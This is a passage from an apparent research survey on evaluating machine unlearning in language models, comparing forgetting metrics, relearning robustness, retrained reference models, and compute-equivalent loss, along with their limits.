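Researchers can check whether a measure is accurate if they know which models have learned something. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 measures in *OpenUnlearning*, using TOFU's fictitious authors. They trained 30 models on text containing the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar text without them. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

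They also retrained unlearned models and reference models on the forgotten facts, and calculated

(change in the reference model's score)/(change in the unlearned model's score)

with a maximum of 1. A low result means that models the measure had judged to be successfully unlearned regained the facts suspiciously fast. Results for four of the measures were:

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to relearning |
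|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can finish it) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio (how probable the right answer is compared with wrong ones) | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.48 |

With word overlap, a model that knows the facts scores below one that doesn't about one time in five. Extraction strength did best overall, in a comparison that also considered whether scores changed when the researchers stored the weights less precisely. The tests all used one small model and one kind of knowledge, so the ranking may not hold for a skill such as programming.

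Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods. On their combined forgetting score, the intact model gets 0, and a model that never saw the facts gets 0.31. SimNPO scored 0.32, almost the same as the model that never saw the facts. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, scored 0.97, more than three times the score that complete removal requires. GradDiff came last overall, largely because its unusual behaviour on the forgotten material made it easy to distinguish from a model that had never seen that material.

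Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, proposed three requirements for a measure of unlearning. It should be practical, meaning that it works without a retrained model. It should be exact, meaning that it gives the best possible score to a model retrained without the data to be forgotten and the worst to a model that has forgotten nothing. It should be robust, meaning that the score stays the same after later training on something else.

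Their exactness results show how misleading word overlap can be. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the results imply that Phi-1.5 scored 0.47 on the forget questions before any unlearning, and that a model retrained without the answers scored 0.42. Complete removal would then be a relative drop of only 10 percent for Phi-1.5 and 22 percent for Llama 2. A method that reported an 80 percent drop on this test would have removed far more than the data's influence.

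Miao and colleagues' own measure compares the probabilities a model gives to the most important words in each answer with those from the original open model, before a developer trained it on private data. It uses unseen questions to correct for the general effects of that training. The measure met all three requirements in their tests, but its result is a p-value, which reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the difference. A Phi model that had forgotten nothing scored about 0.00005 with their smallest forget set and 10^−60 with their largest. The measure may work well as a pass-or-fail test, but its scores can't be read as amounts forgotten. It also requires a copy of the model from before the model learned the material, so it doesn't suit knowledge acquired in the original training.

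Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable, or nearly indistinguishable, from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. WMDP doesn't specify which training data to remove, so by their definition it tests whether a capability has been suppressed, not whether a model has unlearned anything.

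They also give an example in which a model scores low but may retain the capability. Suppose a model learns from mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. Making the model fail on those problems would produce a relative drop of 100 percent, but it might still have the general reasoning skill it learned from the solutions. Only comparing it with a retrained model would show whether it should have that skill.

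This definition fits a request to delete someone's records better than an attempt to remove coding ability. No list of documents contains everything that taught a model to program, so researchers would have to decide whether to train the reference model on algebra, logic puzzles or English descriptions of algorithms. Each choice could give a different reference score, and therefore a different percentage.

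### Costs and limits

Measuring compute-equivalent loss takes relatively little extra compute for developers who train their own models. The three smaller ordinary models in the Wikipedia experiment together used about a third as much compute as the largest. Full-sized reference models take far more compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of theirs on 550 billion tokens. Miao and colleagues object that a developer who already had a retrained model wouldn't need unlearning. Their objection is a good reason not to expect a reference for every released model, but researchers can still use references to test a method on smaller models first.

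Each domain also needs its own curve, and a 20-fold setback in training compute may not matter equally to users in biology and in coding. The ratio depends on the ordinary models' training data. If that data had included more biology, those models would have needed less compute to match an altered model's biology loss, and the same alteration would have looked larger.

An altered model may not resemble any ordinary one, either. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model is bad mainly at medicine, unlike a 22-million-parameter model, which is bad at everything. Even on medical text, the two could have the same average loss while making different mistakes. Shilov and colleagues checked individual tokens and found that masking had raised losses broadly across biology text, rather than making a few tokens extremely improbable. This makes their average more credible, but the same check on a heavily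 pruned model might give a different result. Once the largest OPT model's code perplexity had risen 64-fold, the model was probably worse at code than even the smallest intact OPT model, so no point on the family's curve would match it.

Finally, two models with equal loss may not be equally useful. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which benchmark scores were noisy and only weakly related to loss. A compute ratio based on loss should therefore be reported with at least one test of what the model can do.

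### When a plain percentage is enough

A percentage is enough to rank two removal methods on the same model and test if retain-set losses are similar and neither score has fallen below the reference model's.

A percentage is also enough when people care about the score itself. If a company wants to know how often its support chatbot gives medical advice, a fall from 40 percent of relevant conversations to 2 percent answers the question. The company doesn't need to know what size of ordinary model would behave the same way. It would need a relearning test only if customers could retrain the chatbot or the company planned to update it.
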